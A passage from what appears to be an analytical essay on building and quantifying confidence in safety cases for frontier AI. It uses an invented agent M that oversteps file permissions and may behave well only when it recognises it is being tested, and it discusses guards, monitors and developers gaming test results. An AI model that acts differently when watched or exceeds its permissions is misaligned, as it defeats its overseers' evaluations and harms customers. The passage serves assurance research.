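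These replies are more convincing for aircraft than for agent M. Aircraft engineers can cite long experience with similar designs to argue that their list of hazards is complete. M's developer has no comparable record to support the claim that M behaves the same way when it does not recognise a test. Rushby acknowledges that assurance depends on being able to know and enumerate the possibilities, and that opaque software produced by machine learning puts this in question. He suggests gathering some of the evidence while the system is running, which he presents as a subject for research. Bloomfield and Rushby add that finding reasons for safety after a system is built may be infeasible for AI, because such systems lack the structure and design that could provide them.

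A strict deductive case for a frontier model may therefore remain unsupported for a long time. A developer under pressure could be tempted to mark a side claim as true on weak evidence, and the deductive logic above it would then make the conclusion look proven. An openly defeasible argument makes the uncertainty clearer, since "M normally behaves as it does in tests" implies that there are exceptions. But its author can stop there, without naming the exceptions or showing that M is not one of them.

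The two sides differ less in practice. Rushby recommends inductive methods while the case is being built, and would keep a record of every challenge and response. *Assurance 2.0* asks for reasoning that is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". It also suggests marking each gap in an early draft with a side claim that reads "something missing here". Because this claim has no evidence, the gap stays visible. Even a finished case may contain a step that is not deductive if the developer identifies the gap and justifies accepting it. The two sides still disagree about whether someone must eventually turn each "normally" into a stated assumption and take responsibility for it.

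Rushby's requirement seems better for a deployment decision, even where no developer can yet meet it. A board that reads "M normally behaves as it does in tests" has little idea what it is relying on. If it reads instead that the claim is unsupported because nobody has shown that M behaves the same way when it does not recognise a test, it knows which experiment to ask for and what unproven assumption it would be relying on if it deployed M without one.

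## Weighing evidence that points both ways

A team can establish by logic alone that the claim about agent M, the invented example, is unsupported. But the board can't learn from that verdict how strong the evidence is or which open doubt matters most. To find that out, people have to judge how strongly each result counts for or against the claim. Many researchers use probabilities for this, but many working safety engineers distrust the resulting numbers.

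### How strongly a result counts

Hypothesis H1 is that the claim holds, so M oversteps in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks in use. Hypothesis H2 is that M oversteps in about 6% of tasks in use, the rate the evaluator found in its own tasks.

A result favours H1 if it is more probable under H1 than under H2. The likelihood ratio in favour of H1 is the first probability divided by the second. Suppose the developer's clean test run (result A) has a probability of 0.95 under H1 and 0.05 under H2. The ratio is then 19. If the result were equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio would be 1 and the result would not be evidence for either.

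Skipping this step and asking only how probable the claim is once the evidence is in can make uninformative evidence look strong. *Assurance 2.0* gives the example of a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether the outcome of a test is correct. The engineers validated their oracle extensively on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. The oracle could have done just as well on the old version whether or not it is sound for the new one, so without further information the validation does not support the claim that it is sound for the new version. Finding C, M's remarks that it is being tested, raises the same problem for result A, because an M that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the developer's suite as easily as an M that always behaves well.

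Philosophers have proposed many formulas for the strength of evidence, which they call confirmation measures. I. J. Good, who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that the weights of independent results can be added together. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure that runs from −1 to 1:

[P(E | H1) − P(E | H2)] / [P(E | H1) + P(E | H2)],

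where P(E | H1) is the probability of the evidence if H1 is true. Other measures compare the probability of the claim before and after the evidence, so they also depend on how probable the claim was at the start.

| Evidence about agent M (invented) | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 | Likelihood ratio for H1 | Good's weight (base 10) | Kemeny and Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A, if the team trusts the suite | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
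| Result A, once finding C undercuts the suite | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Result B, 6 violations in 100 long tasks | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Finding C has no row of its own because it is a reason to give result A less weight. Good's weights for A and B add up to 0.68 in favour of the claim if the suite is trusted, but to 0.40 against it if C undercuts the suite.

In most cases, *Assurance 2.0* suggests rating these measures "low", "medium" or "high" instead of putting numbers on them, much as the reviewers of DeepMind's case used five grades. Most of the benefit comes from having to imagine how the evidence could have arisen if the claim were false, which an author with a good test result may otherwise never do.

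### Four probabilities for agent M

To calculate how probable H2 is, the team also needs a prior, its probability before anyone has seen the results. Suppose it gives H2 30% and H1 70%. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of H2 by a ratio for each result:

odds of H2 = (0.3 / 0.7) × [P(A | H2) / P(A | H1)] × [P(B | H2) / P(B | H1)].

If the team trusts the suite and includes both results, the odds are 0.43 × (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.8 / 0.2), or about 0.09, which is a probability of 8.3%. The other figures in the table come from the same formula.

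| Probability of H2 (invented example) | Without result B | With result B |
|---|---|---|
| Result A, suite trusted | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Result A, suite undercut by finding C | 21.3% | 52% |

A developer who cited only its clean run would put the probability of H2 at 2.2%. Adding the evaluator's six violations raises that to 8.3%. Adding finding C instead raises it to 21.3%, even though C contains no violation. With both added, H2 is slightly more probable than H1.

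All the inputs are judgements, and the counts explain very little of them. If the developer's suite were a fair sample of real use and M behaved the same way in it, an M that oversteps in 6% of tasks would have about one chance in 10⁸¹ of completing 3,000 tasks without a violation. The 0.05 therefore reflects doubt about the suite, such as the possibility that it leaves out the tasks in which M oversteps. Like the 0.05, the 0.2 for result B under H1 measures confidence in a warrant. It is the team's estimate of the chance that the evaluator's tasks are so unlike real use that M fails them but still meets its limit.

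Using 0.95 as an input also favors the developer, because it requires assuming that if M meets its limit, it does so by a wide margin. If M overstepped in exactly 1 task in 1,000, it would have only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without overstepping. To have a 95% chance, it would have to overstep in no more than about 1 task in 58,000.

The team can vary its judgements to see which ones affect the result. Changing the prior for H2 to 10% lowers the figure from 52% to 22%, and changing it to 50% raises the figure to 72%. With the original prior, the figure would be 35% if the team thought result B twice as likely under H1 (0.4 instead of 0.2). *Assurance 2.0* describes such "what if" experiments as enlightening, although it does not advocate the numbers themselves. The range for M is wide enough that a board should not rely on whether the figure is just above or just below 50%.

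Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that A and B are independent once the team knows which hypothesis is true, which may well be false. For example, the 0.6 could come from assuming that, if H2 is true, there is a 58% chance that M behaves well in any test it recognises. Result A would then have been certain in that case, and M would otherwise have had the original 5% chance of passing. An M that behaves well in tests might also have recognised some of the evaluator's tasks, making result B less likely. If the probability of result B were 0.7 for such an M and 0.94 for one that does not behave well in tests, the average would still be 0.8, but the probability of H2 would be 49% instead of 52%.

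The two hypotheses also leave out the rates between them. If M oversteps in 0.3% of tasks, it breaks its limit but stays far below 6%. A full calculation would assign some probability to such rates, so not all of the remaining 48% should count as support for the claim.

### Carrying confidence up the argument

Agent M's argument has one branch. In a larger case, a team that has assigned a confidence to each claim at the bottom needs a rule for combining them into a confidence for the claim at the top. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries two rules from the Assurance 2.0 method on an invented claim that a company could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI model offline within 7 days. The paper assigns illustrative confidences of 0.6 to the claim that monitoring detects every new attack within a day, 0.9 to the claim that staff update the safety case within five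 days, and 0.8 to the claim that they then take the model offline within a day.

Under the product rule, the team multiplies the three confidences, which gives 0.43. Under the sum of doubts rule, it subtracts each confidence from 1 to get doubts of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. These add up to 0.7, which leaves a confidence of 0.30.

The product is correct only if the claims are independent, and the paper points out that they are not, since the same budget and the same people may serve all three. The paper says that the sum of doubts also assumes independence, but this method gives a lower bound on confidence however the claims are related. The upper bound is 0.6, the confidence in the weakest claim, because all three claims together cannot be more likely to be true than the weakest one alone. Without knowing how the claims are connected, the team can conclude only that its confidence should lie between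 0.30 and 0.60.

These figures leave out the four side claims in the same piece of argument, such as the condition that each activity starts without delay. When the paper includes them, confidence falls to 0.2 by the product rule and to 0 by the sum of doubts. The paper also calculates that, to reach 95% confidence overall, each of the seven components would need about 99.3% under either rule. It considers that extremely hard for claims about future attacks, and the seven components are only a small part of a full case. For a severe harm, even 95% might be far too low.

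The rules are part of the problem. A team that replaces one vague claim with five precise ones has probably improved its case, but its confidence score will fall because there are more doubts to count. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) had proposed both rules, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* they no longer recommend either for general use. They found that the calculated confidence in the top-level claim is always very low and hardly depends on the shape of the argument.

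In their new method, the rule depends on why several claims support another. The supporting claims may cover different circumstances, or they may address the same concerns in different ways, as when engineers both test a program and analyse its code. When they address the same concerns, confidence in the upper claim can be higher than confidence in any of the claims supporting it. In a simple example, either of two claims would be enough to support the one above, and the doubts about them are 0.1 and 0.2. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both claims fail is 0.02.

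### When more support leaves less confidence

Engineers have long relied on diversity to catch errors, for instance by having two teams write separate versions of the same software. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood examined whether diverse arguments might similarly raise confidence.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, worked through a simplified example with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. The claim was about how often a safety system fails when called on. One line of argument relied on testing, and the other on verification, which means checking the software against its specification. In a fairly plausible version, adding verification cut the doubt to a third of what testing alone had left. But in other cases from the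 same model, adding an entirely favourable second line of argument lowered confidence in the claim. They took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

Agent M shows one way this could happen. Suppose the developer runs a second suite with stricter scoring, which also counts borderline actions such as opening a file M did not need, and M passes with none. If M meets its limit, it has an 80% chance of this result, since even a well-behaved agent sometimes opens an unnecessary file. Under H2, M is certain to pass if it behaves well in tests it recognises, and has a 5% chance otherwise. The chance that it behaves well in such tests is again 58%.

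| Evidence considered (invented example, without result B) | Probability of H2 |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Second suite alone | 24.3% |
| Result A alone, suite undercut by finding C | 21.3% |
| Result A and the second suite | 24.6% |

Either suite's result alone makes H2 less probable, but once the team has result A, the second suite's result makes H2 more probable. After result A, if M breaks its limit, it is very probably the kind that behaves well in tests, because the other kind would probably have failed. An M of that kind is more likely to produce a spotless record than one that meets its limit is. If the developer had treated the two suites as independent, it would have calculated 16.9% and reported that the second suite had strengthened its case.

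The effect depends on the two suites sharing a weakness. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a formula from Bloomfield and Rushby for how much a further result adds. A result adds most if it is surprising given the earlier evidence but expected if the claim is true. A clean result from a third suite that M can recognise would be unsurprising, so it would add little. A clean record from closely watched real work would be much more informative, because M would probably not produce one if it behaved well only in tests.

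### Sources that flatly disagree

In the calculations so far, the team had to divide all of its belief between H1 and H2, even if it mostly did not know which was true. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the team leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose a reviewer thinks that result A, after finding C, justifies 0.35 of belief in H1 and leaves 0.65 uncommitted, and that result B justifies 0.6 of belief in H2 and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. To combine the results, the reviewer multiplies each of the two numbers for A by each of the two numbers for B.

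| Invented example | Result B supports H2 (0.6) | Result B leaves uncommitted (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Result A supports H1 (0.35)** | 0.21, conflict | 0.14, H1 |
| **Result A leaves uncommitted (0.65)** | 0.39, H2 | 0.26, uncommitted |

H1 and H2 can't both be true, so the 0.21 can't be assigned to either. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the other three products until they add up to 1. This gives 0.18 for H1, 0.49 for H2 and 0.33 uncommitted. A board would learn that the evidence favours H2 and that a third of the belief is uncommitted. The 52% probability from Bayes' rule has no separate figure for ignorance.

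However, discarding the conflict can give a badly wrong answer. Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, imagined two doctors examining the same patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible. Multiplying their figures for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 is conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales 0.0001 up to 1, which makes a brain tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

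The rule's answer would be right if each doctor had truly excluded the other's diagnosis, because only a tumour would be left. But people who assign zero to a possibility seldom mean they could not be wrong. Suppose each doctor gives 98% to their favoured diagnosis and 1% to a tumour, and leaves 1% uncommitted. The same rule then gives about 49% each to meningitis and concussion, and the tumour falls from certainty to 1.5%, although each doctor's figures have changed by only one percentage point.

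A team that uses this method should therefore report how much conflict it discarded. The figure was 0.21 for agent M and 0.9999 for the two doctors. With conflict as high as the doctors', it is sensible to find out which of them is mistaken before combining anything.

### Counting resolved doubts

Supporters of eliminative argumentation often use Baconian counts of resolved doubts instead of probabilities. The idea comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who named it after Francis Bacon. Agent M still scores 0|2 by this method, which means only that the team does not yet have a reason to believe that M meets its limit, not that M breaks it.

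Graydon (2016), a NASA researcher, objected to how safety engineers have used these counts. Cohen's scale only ranks degrees of support, so doing arithmetic with it is unjustified, just as no one can calculate runners' average speed from their finishing order. A score of 1|2 does not mean a 50% chance of safety. A careful search for doubts can also make the score worse. If a reviewer of M notices a third doubt, 1|2 becomes 1|3, although M has not changed and the team now knows more about it.

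Counts do little to show whether resolving a doubt raises confidence or only restores it. Probabilities are more useful because the answer depends on what the earlier number allowed for. Suppose the developer repeats its tests without the cues that M recognises, and everyone agrees that finding C no longer matters. If nobody considered test recognition when setting the probability of result A under H2 at 0.05, resolving C only restores that 0.05 and, leaving result B aside, H2 returns to 2.2%. But if 0.03 of the 0.05 was an allowance for test recognition, removing it leaves 0.02, and H2 falls to 0.9%.

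When a doubt is resolved, a team that had already allowed for it should become more confident, while a team that had not should return to its earlier confidence. The repeated tests also add new evidence in the developer's favour. But a team that failed to notice an important doubt in its own transcripts has reason to expect it missed others. METR drew a similar conclusion when it learned privately about faults in one of Anthropic's experiments.

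### Whether to trust the numbers

Anyone can produce plausible figures for an example they invented, as with the four probabilities for agent M. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA collected twelve proposals and found that researchers had mostly supported their methods with such examples. Five of the proposals used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages.

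For each proposal, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published example and then change it until the method gave an implausible answer. They succeeded with nine of the twelve. Two others had no example they could reproduce, and the last had an example unsuitable as a basis for counterexamples.

Several of the failures involve conflicting evidence. In one Dempster-Shafer method, an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards scored 0.801 for sufficiency. Graydon and Holloway then added an operating history that counted strongly against the safety claim. The score fell only to 0.777, and the method still rated the argument acceptable, because 22 favourable items outweighed one very unfavourable one.

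In another version, they replaced the good evidence for a single hazard with bad evidence, and the score fell to 0.765. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as one combined hazard, and the score dropped to 0.079, which made the argument unacceptable. Neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed, so the result depended on how the hazards were grouped.

In a method based on Bayesian networks, a worthless hazard analysis barely changed the result. When confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Another method scored a hazard log on whether it had an independent checker and whether there was information on the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could score very well, because the method counted the existence of that record and ignored what it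 showed.

Graydon and Holloway worry most that a team will use a good overall score as an excuse not to investigate a bad result. Accepted practice is to find out why a test failed before tolerating the failure. The calculation for agent M carries the same risk. A developer who trusts its suite could tell the board that H2 has a probability of only 8.3%, and the board might never ask what happened in the six tasks where M overstepped.

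They also found little evidence that the methods work. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed small pieces of argument, and their answers differed from the method's about as much as from their own earlier answers. But the researchers had used the same students to set the method's parameters. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed, but none of them had data on whether it would. Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on any of the twelve methods to decide which critical systems to deploy.

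Their counterexamples do not show that the methods usually fail. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method could give strange answers in odd cases and still be accurate most of the time, but point out that studies with typical analysts and typical arguments would have to show this. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results, whether the results survive harmless changes in how the argument is written, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

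The suggestion about similar results comes with a warning that a method which always answers "medium" is perfectly repeatable but measures nothing. This applies to a proposal in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* to get the numbers at the bottom of the argument from a panel of language models instead of human experts. The proposal is meant to make the numbers reproducible and more transparent, but neither quality would make them accurate.

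Practitioners share many of these doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. They most often relied on peer review, on raising and answering defeaters, and on checklists. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods, five had no opinion or gave an unclear answer, and one was positive. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative information to a single number, or that the results would be trustworthy. Others mentioned the extra work and the lack of guidance. The one participant with a positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the inputs. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and unpopular methods can still be sound. Still, the interviews suggest that a developer who presents a calculated confidence level will often face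 a sceptical reviewer.

Some researchers have tried to remove the causes of this scepticism. In *Certus* (2025), Diemert and Weber introduce a language in which assessors describe their confidence in deliberately vague words and write the rules for combining it as expressions that others can inspect. In a follow-up, *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), they estimate that Certus takes less effort on average than Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory, but requires more decisions in the worst case. They designed Certus themselves, and less effort does not make the output more accurate. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) addresses a different limitation by updating confidence while the system is operating.

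Bloomfield and Rushby give the fullest reply. They point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby also give an example that favours their critics, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers were seriously concerned about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

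In Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to the counterexamples, a team first checks that the argument is logically sound, then looks for defeaters and deals with them, and only then assigns probabilities to the remaining uncertainty. They maintain that this order protects their method from the failures that Graydon and Holloway found. It plausibly prevents the worst of them, since a team would have to deal with the bad operating history before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers mainly to compare the cost of more evidence with the confidence it would add, and to find the weak parts of an argument. But avoiding known counterexamples is a lower standard than predicting which systems are safe, and it leaves most of the research that Graydon and Holloway asked for undone.

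Under Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the team could not yet calculate any confidence in agent M's safety case, because finding C and result B are both unresolved. The four probabilities can still help the team decide what to investigate. If the developer could show that finding C does not matter, the probability of H2 would fall from 52% to 8.3%. If someone instead showed that the evaluator's tasks are no guide to real use, so that result B no longer counted, it would fall only to 21.3%. With these inputs, the experiment on test recognition should come first unless it costs much more. If that experiment showed that result A is worthless, the probability of H2 would rise to 63%.

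## Resolving a doubt, accepting it or reopening it

### Which doubt to tackle first

In the invented example of agent M, settling finding C (M's remarks that it is being tested) would raise confidence more than settling result B (6 violations in 100 long tasks). That comparison left out how much work each investigation takes and how likely each doubt is to be correct. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a method that includes both.

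The team starts with defeaters that threaten the logical soundness of the argument, such as a doubt about a reasoning step. It then takes those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument. The remaining defeaters each get a score:

score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) / (*w*₃ × effort).

Probability is the team's estimate that investigation will sustain the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. The team judges effort on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses the three weights.

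The paper applies the method to its invented cyber misuse claim, the one with the 7-day limit, using only hypothetical inputs. One doubt is that novel attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. The other is that managers under pressure to keep the model running have ignored shutdown rules.

| | Attacks go unnoticed | Managers ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
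| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score, with all weights at 1 | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team would investigate the unnoticed attacks first. That doubt is more probable, matters more and takes less effort, so it would come first under any positive weights. Even in a closer case, the effort weight could never change the order, because it divides every score by the same number. This is a flaw in the formula, since the weight's purpose in the paper is to help teams with few resources.

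The probabilities may not distinguish one doubt from another either. When the researchers had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini estimate them for eight defeaters in the wider cyber case, seven of the eight averages fell between 62% and 73%. The method also treats the doubts as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is often unrealistic.

The step about large changes is more useful than the score, because a large change can make earlier work worthless. If result B leads the developer to retrain M, any tests it has already run to answer finding C will apply only to the old version. So the developer should first read the six transcripts behind B, which takes an afternoon. It can start the expensive experiment on test recognition once it knows it wants to release this version of M.

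### Refuting the doubt with new evidence

For finding C, the new evidence would come from re-running the tests without the cues that M recognises. Most of the effort goes into building tests that resemble real work closely enough. The developer needs a count of zero, and also evidence that M did not recognise the new tests or that recognising them does not change its behaviour.

The easiest abuse is to repeat a test until it comes out clean. *Assurance 2.0* points out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if earlier failures are ignored. It proposes replacing the claim "passed N tests" with a claim of N successive passes and no other failures. If M oversteps in exactly 1 task in 1,000, a single run has only about a 5% chance of being clean, but 20 runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one clean run that the developer could show the board. The safety case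 should therefore list every run, including any that the developer abandoned.

### Changing the system

If the doubt is right, the developer has to change M or its surroundings. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a model that engineers use to decide where to intervene. Engineers can make errors rarer, correct an error before it causes a loss, bring the system to a safe stop, or help people recover from a loss. The developer could train M to respect permissions, add a filter that blocks forbidden deletions, halt M after a blocked attempt, and back up customers' files.

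Bloomfield and Rushby distrust adjusting the model on its own. The company and national safety frameworks they had examined by 2024 relied on this approach, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They prefer to add a guard, a separate component that checks the system's behaviour as it runs. This works best where checking an action is simpler than producing the right one. For example, a filter that compares each deletion with a list of protected files is much easier to verify than M.

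A change can introduce new hazards. For example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay then have to analyse how that system could fail. M's filter might stop M halfway through moving a database and leave the customer with two incomplete copies. The change also makes older test results less relevant, so the developer has to run new tests.

The evaluator has to test the new version on long tasks to show that the change worked. These must include tasks the developer has never seen, because a developer could cheat by training M on the evaluator's original tasks, or by fixing the six violations without fixing their cause. Even if another 100 tasks produced no violations, that would show only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below M's limit would take nearly 3,000 tasks without a violation.

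A safety case can present a partial fix honestly if it also lists the problems the fix doesn't solve. *Defeater Cards* gives the example of a drone that combines radar, a camera and aircraft position broadcasts to avoid collisions. In conditions such as glare or radar clutter, the sensors disagree and the drone switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The card records that some airframes cannot use this fix and that several sensors could still degrade at once, and it leaves the defeater open.

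### Narrowing the claim

A developer can also keep the system as it is and claim less, for example by claiming a lower safety level. Some safety standards grade systems from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. In an example from *Assurance 2.0*, engineers who are 90% confident that a system reaches level 3 might, with some further modelling, become 99% confident that it is better than level 2. This makes sense if level 2 is good enough for the intended use.

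The other way is to cover fewer situations. M's developer could exclude long tasks, but it would lose the customers who want M for those tasks. The exclusion has to apply to the product as well as the document. Suppose 5% of customers' tasks resemble the evaluator's, and M oversteps in 6% of those and in no others. The developer would have to turn away more than two thirds of those tasks to bring the overall rate of overstepping below 1 in 1,000. A sentence in the user guide is unlikely to turn away that many, but a limit built into the software might. The developer can check by counting the long tasks that still get through.

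A series of reasonable-looking restrictions can leave a claim that covers no real work at all. The shares in this table are invented too.

| M oversteps in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ... | Objection that the new wording avoids | Share of intended use covered |
|---|---|---|
| tasks in use | None | 100% |
| short tasks in use | M overstepped in long tasks | 80% |
| short tasks in use with precise instructions | Vague instructions may have caused the violations | 40% |
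| short tasks in use with precise instructions, of kinds that the developer tested | Customers may set unfamiliar tasks | 30% |
| tasks in the developer's test suite | M may behave differently when it recognises a test | 0% |

The last claim is well supported because it says little more than result A, but it only describes how M behaves in the developer's tests, which was not the original question. Each edit answers a real objection, so a reviewer who sees only the latest one may find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to compare the current wording with the original and check what share of the intended use it still covers. If the developer still plans to sell M for every kind of task, a claim covering 30% of them cannot justify the release, however strong the evidence.

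### Adding an independent line of argument

The developer can argue that any attempt by M to overstep would fail, instead of defending the claim that M rarely tries. For example, it might restrict M's credentials so that M cannot delete protected files. This argument needs its own evidence and preferably its own team. It helps most if it would still hold if the first argument failed, and finding C has no bearing on what M's credentials allow.

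Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable overall. But they warn that engineers cannot simply assume the components fail independently, and that it is very hard to say how much diversity helps in a particular system. The drone's safety argument, for example, treated the combination of sensors as redundancy, but when the sensors were poorly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. The resulting drops in confidence delayed evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights.

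M's filter could fail in the same way if it has to infer from the user's instructions which files are off limits. Suppose the filter stops 99% of violations when instructions are clear but only half when they are vague. Suppose also that half of M's violations in long tasks follow vague instructions. A team that tested the filter only with clear instructions would expect it to cut the 6% rate to 0.06%, but the actual rate would be about 1.5%, some 25 times higher. The team should therefore test the filter on the tasks in which M is most likely to overstep.

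The usual abuse is to present several versions of one argument as independent. For example, a monitor built from another copy of M may share the weakness that caused the doubt.

### Accepting a residual doubt

Some doubts remain after the developer has tried every response it can afford. *Assurance 2.0* does not require the developer to remove them all, but someone must have examined each one and consciously decided what to do about it. A residual doubt is one whose risk the developer has assessed and openly accepted. Accepting a doubt saves the developer the cost of further work, but whoever accepts it takes responsibility for the risk.

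*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* summarises the three kinds of residual doubt that Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish. It tentatively adds a fourth, contextual doubt, because the original three concern the safety case itself and may miss changes in the world around an AI system.

| Kind | What is in doubt | Invented example for agent M |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the lower claims guarantee the one above | The list of task types may omit a rare one. |
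| Evidential | The quality or sufficiency of the evidence, including small faults that affect many items | The scoring script occasionally misses a borderline violation in every test. |
| Interior | Whether a logically valid step is sound in the context of use | A step assumes that protected files carry a label, but some customers never label theirs. |
| Contextual | Outside conditions that the developer cannot control | Another company changes a tool that M depends on. |

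The kind of doubt suggests what a developer should check before accepting it. A scoring fault that looks negligible in one test needs to be assessed across all of them, because it pushes every result in the same direction. Small doubts also add up. If a developer accepts ten unrelated doubts and each has a 1% chance of being serious, the chance that at least one is serious is nearly 10%.

Accepting a doubt takes little work, so it is easy to abuse. As a launch approaches, a team can relabel its open defeaters as residual and call the case finished. The *Defeater Cards* template makes this harder to hide, because it records whether each defeater is open, mitigated or residual, how severe it is, and what risk remains. M's developer could reasonably accept the doubt about the scoring script once it knows how often the script makes mistakes, but it could not accept result B, because a rate sixty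 times the limit is not a minor risk.

### Hazards that nobody can assess in advance

Accepting a doubt requires an estimate of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, which nobody can provide for some AI hazards. The cyber misuse case relies on monitoring after release because developers cannot test a model for types of attack that nobody has thought of. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* supposes that a doubt remains about whether the monitoring would notice a new attack within a day. To accept that doubt, experts would have to estimate how likely a late discovery is and how much damage it would cause, but they cannot do this convincingly for an attack whose nature they don't know.

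The researchers expect the same circularity to arise with other AI harms and other types of argument. As they read it, Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment but offers no method for doing one. They suggest putting more weight on resilience (the ability to recover from a shock) and arguing that it will be sufficient.

Resilience is a promising answer where the harm is reversible. Backups can restore a customer's files whatever made M delete them, so the developer can test recovery without predicting the cause. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some losses, such as the loss of secret information, are permanent. If M sends a confidential document to a stranger, no backup will help, so it would be safer to keep such documents out of M's reach. Bloomfield and Rushby add that resilience to events outside the design assumptions is much harder to engineer than resilience to expected ones,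 and that the extra resources it needs can make the system more expensive and worse at handling ordinary faults.

### Keeping the case provisional

Because some doubts depend on what happens later, a safety case should state when it stops being valid. The simplest way is to set an expiry date, after which nobody may rely on the case without a new review. This ensures a review is due even if nobody noticed that conditions had changed. However, if renewal becomes routine, reviewers may sign the same document without reexamining it.

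Stated conditions can reopen the case sooner. For M, these might include an update to the model, access to a new tool, or a month in which long tasks exceed the share the case allowed for. *Defeater Cards* suggests recording each defeater's trigger and how often that trigger is likely to occur. A team can easily forget future triggers, such as an expected change in regulation, if the record contains only current problems.

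A condition does little good unless someone has to act on it within a set time, as the cyber misuse claim requires. In the trial case for the invented robotics company, Barrett and colleagues list three challenges to a similar claim about taking an AI system down: the time between detection and response, growth in capability during the period the claim covers, and code already in products the company has shipped. Similarly, withdrawing M would not undo the work it had already done for customers.

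A dynamic safety case links this process to live data. Cârlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose software that helps developers create a case and partly automates its revision. They borrow safety performance indicators from the self-driving car industry. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, and the claim is called into question if the measurement crosses a set threshold. The subjective logic method mentioned earlier goes further by adjusting the level of confidence during operation.

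Choosing a threshold means balancing false alarms against missed problems. Suppose M's developer counts violations in every 2,000 tasks and reopens the case at three. If M's true rate is exactly at the limit, the developer will reopen the case about a third of the time, but will miss a rate three times the limit only 6% of the time. Raising the threshold to five lowers the chance of a false alarm at the limit to about 5% but raises the chance of missing the threefold rate to 28%. Three is the better choice because M can destroy customers' files and a review is a comparatively small burden.

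Indicators detect only what someone chose to measure. *Defeater Cards* objects that continuous assurance systems need their triggers specified in advance and do not handle changes in context. If customers begin to use M for payroll, the number of violations may stay the same while each one does far more damage. Someone therefore has to read the case from time to time and check whether it still describes how people use the system.

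### When failures in use follow clean tests

Suppose a few customers start using M, and staff find 4 violations in its first 2,000 real tasks. That rate is 0.2%, twice the limit. If the developer added the 3,000 earlier tests that found no violations, the rate would fall to 0.08%, which is within the limit. But the claim is about real use, so the developer should not combine the two sets of results unless someone can show that they measure the same thing.

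All four violations occurred in real use. If they had fallen at random among all 5,000 tasks, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 39. This suggests that the tests do not represent real use, which counts against the warrant linking the two and reopens every other claim that depends on the same test suite.

Four violations in 2,000 real tasks do not yet prove that M breaks its 0.1% limit, since a model that oversteps in exactly 1 task in 1,000 would produce four or more about 14% of the time. But the claim that M stays within the limit is no longer supported, because the 95% upper bound on its violation rate in real use is now about 0.46%. To bring that bound down to 0.1%, M would have to complete roughly 7,150 further real tasks without a violation. If staff stopped checking every task and relied on customers' complaints, that record would be weaker evidence, since some violations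 would go unreported.

The developer can learn more from the four failures by rerunning each task several times as a test. If M oversteps in these tests too, the old suite probably lacked tasks of that kind, and the developer should add them. If M behaves well every time, it may be responding to the test setting, which would strengthen finding C.

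## Choosing whether to deploy while the evidence still disagrees

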